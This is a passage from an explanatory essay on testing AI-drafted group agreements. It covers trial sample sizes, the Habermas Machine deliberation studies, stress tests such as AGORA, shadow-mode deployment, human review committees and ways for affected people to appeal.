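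The figure 0.6 is the average of the two acceptance rates. The figures 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to the 5% risk and the 80% chance. Together, the two arms need 186 schools and, with twelve people at each school, 2,232 participants. Counting people instead of schools would exaggerate the evidence, because six people who judge the same standard at the same school are not six independent tests of the method.

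A 20-point gap between schools can come from a small difference in how likely each voter is to accept a standard. If each of six voters independently accepts it with a probability of 94%, all six accept it 69% of the time. If that probability is 89%, all six accept it half the time.

Other questions need other numbers of schools.

| What the trial has to show | Schools needed |
|---|---|
| A difference between 70% and 50%, with separate arms | 93 in each arm |
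| A difference between 70% and 60%, with separate arms | 356 in each arm |
| A difference between 70% and 50%, when every school votes on both standards | About 96 in total |
| That the predicted standard is at most 10 points less acceptable than the negotiated one, if the true rate is 70% for both | 330 in each arm |

Having every school vote on both standards means the trial can recruit far fewer schools. The figure in the table assumes that a school's verdict on one standard is independent of its verdict on the other. If schools that accept one tend to accept the other, the trial needs even fewer. The last row matters to a developer who wants to replace negotiation with prediction. A small trial could easily miss a large gap in acceptance between the two standards, so finding no difference wouldn't show that they are equally acceptable.

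*Personality engineering with AI agents* also describes how to combine human observations with a language model's predictions, correct for the model's errors, and calculate the cheapest mix of observations and predictions. This could reduce the number of schools needed, but only if the model predicts the votes reasonably well.

### What people think of AI drafts

No published trial follows all these steps. The nearest evidence comes from the Habermas Machine, a Google DeepMind system that drafts statements for groups of people who disagree. It is named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who thought that rational people would agree if they deliberated under ideal conditions. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested it in experiments with 5,734 people in the UK.

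Typically, five people each wrote a short opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One model drafted many possible group statements. A second model predicted how each person would rank them, and the system combined these rankings as in a ranked-choice election. The participants then ranked the top statements themselves and criticized the winner, and the system wrote revised versions for another vote.

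To compare the system with people, Tessler and colleagues recruited 75 groups of six and made one member of each the mediator, with a bonus for writing statements that the group preferred. The other members preferred the system's statement to the mediator's 56% of the time. The system's statements were longer (about 126 words versus 105), but participants still agreed with them more after the researchers adjusted for length. The human mediators had some training but were not professionals, so the result doesn't show that the system would beat an experienced negotiator.

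Participants' criticisms improved the drafts. In three sets of groups, people preferred the revised statement to the original 64% to 68% of the time. They might have preferred it only because they had worked on it, so the researchers ran another experiment in which one version of the system received the criticisms and another did not. Groups ranked the statements written with the criticisms higher.

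The process also changed opinions. In one set of groups, the share whose members all took the same side rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. Groups whose members only read and rated each other's opinions moved no closer together. The initial statements gave minority opinions about as much weight as their share of the group (29%), and the revised ones gave them more (36%). Tessler and colleagues found similar results in an online assembly of 200 people chosen to represent the UK population.

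This is good evidence that people will accept AI drafts when they have supplied the opinions and can criticize the result. It is weaker evidence for virtual bargaining, because the participants had no fallback and did not have to give anything up. A person can endorse a statement as a fair account of a disagreement without conceding anything. The study also did not test whether the system could predict an agreement that people had reached without it.

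A fairly small model trained on participants' own rankings worked better than Gemini 1.5 Pro, a larger and newer model that was only prompted. Both models are old now, but the comparison suggests that a developer should train the predictor on real parties' choices before concluding that prediction has failed.

Later work mostly extends the system without repeating the human comparison. In *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) suggest dividing 1,000 residents into 100 tables of ten, finding common ground at each table, and then combining the tables in stages so that people can inspect the statements along the way. They also warn that the model may predict preferences less accurately for people who write in non-standard English. A trial should therefore report errors separately for each group. *Habermolt* (2026) has AI representatives deliberate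 on people's behalf, to spare them the reading, writing and repeated participation that the original process requires. This is closer to virtual bargaining but removes some of the human involvement that the 2024 evidence depends on.

*Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025) reports that a simple alternative, which generates many statements and keeps the best, outscored the paper's version of the Habermas Machine. Language models did the scoring, so the result can't replace a vote by the people concerned.

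### Changing the inputs on purpose

A method could do well in a trial and still depend on choices unrelated to the parties' interests. Stress tests can check for this, and they need no participants, so a developer can run them whenever it changes the method. The table shows the expected result if the method works.

| Change | Expected result | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Reword the instructions without changing their meaning | Same standard | More changes than in repeated runs with the same wording |
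| Use another language model | Same standard | The choice of model decides a disputed term |
| Improve one party's fallback | That party does at least as well as before | It does worse, or large changes never have any effect |
| Use another solution rule | Same standard, or a difference that the developer can explain | The developer can't justify the rule that decided the result |
| Split one party in two and halve the weights | Same standard | The party gains by splitting |
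| Add a party that the developer left out | Nobody ends up below their fallback | The original standard harms the new party |
| Let one party lie about its preferences | The liar gains little or nothing | Lying pays, or pushes another party below its fallback |
| Stop the agents from seeing one another's messages | Fewer concessions that answer the other side | The same concessions as before |

The expected result for fallbacks follows from Nash's rule, under which improving a party's own fallback never lowers its utility. The parties will often disagree about what a fallback is. If the standard changes depending on which of their honest estimates is used, more computing won't help, and people should choose the fallback openly. The test in the last row repeats one by Jang and colleagues, whose simulated citizens changed sides almost as often when they saw only their own statements.

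In *AGORA*, a good example of this kind of testing, Cho and Wu (2026) studied how much a bus network plan depends on who attends the public meeting. They kept the network, travel demand and route-planning software the same and changed only the people at the meeting. They drew meetings of eight from 64 invented residents, making each meeting either representative or tilted towards a group such as car owners, retired homeowners or people who depend on public transport. GPT-4.1-mini played the residents, who criticized and voted on a plan over up to eight rounds. Cho and Wu describe their aim as "controlled sensitivity analysis, not behavioral realism".

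The kind of meeting made no statistically significant difference to the plans' overall quality on either of two test networks. The process may be robust, or the simulated residents may have been too alike, as the Korean ones were. This kind of stress test is less informative the more alike its agents are.

When Cho and Wu removed the discussion, every type of meeting got the same plan. They conclude that attendance affects the outcome through deliberation. But the version without discussion always picked from a fixed list of published plans, whereas the discussions involved some randomness, which would produce differences even between identical meetings. Comparing the results with repeated runs of the same meeting would separate the effect of attendance from that of randomness, so the first row of the table uses repeated runs as its baseline.

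AGORA also has acceptance tests, called gates. A plan passes if the average vote is at least 0.55 out of 1, no more than 20% of travel demand goes unserved, and the differences between groups stay within set limits. With the same limits, 90% to 100% of runs passed on the smaller network but only 20% to 50% on the larger one. A developer should therefore use pilot cases to set the limits for each application, and not change them afterwards. Virtual bargaining would also need a stricter voting rule. If seven residents vote 0.63 and the eighth votes 0, the average is 0.55 and the plan passes the vote, even though the eighth resident rejects it completely.

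### Limited use with a way back

A method that passes these tests could first run in *shadow mode*, where it produces decisions but nobody acts on them. The school's staff would keep deciding which messages to pass on to parents, while the tutor recorded what it would have done. The staff can be wrong too, so reviewers should judge a random sample of the cases where the two differ, without knowing which decision came from the tutor.

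Shadow mode can't show how people will react to a standard. For example, pupils may write less once they know that the tutor's reports reach their parents. The next step would be to apply the standard for a short period to decisions that are easy to reverse. Rare mistakes could still go undetected, since 300 cases without a serious error are consistent with a true error rate of about 1%.

Levine and colleagues suggested a human committee that accepts or rejects agreements between AI debaters. A committee with members from every party could review standards in use the same way, but it might start approving everything it receives. The developer can check for this by occasionally submitting a standard that leaves one party worse off than it would be without an agreement. If the committee often approves these, its approval of other standards is weak evidence that they are acceptable to every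 party.

The people affected also need a way to object. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports that critics of the Habermas Machine often argue that endorsement alone is not enough and that people must be able to trace and contest how a system represents them. In their 2026 paper, Tessler and colleagues propose letting participants see and correct the system's predictions of their preferences. A pupil using the tutor could see what the system assumed he wanted and what it gave up on his behalf. A person should decide any appeal, because running the same model again could repeat the mistake.

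Levine and colleagues leave open when a system should return to real negotiation and how it should involve people. Reasonable triggers include a new party, several successful appeals by members of the same party, and a change in somebody's fallback, such as the library opening its homework service. An expiry date would cover changes that nobody notices. The parties should settle in advance what happens if the standard expires before they agree on a new one. If the old standard continues, it becomes the fallback for the next negotiation, and whoever it favours can gain by stalling.
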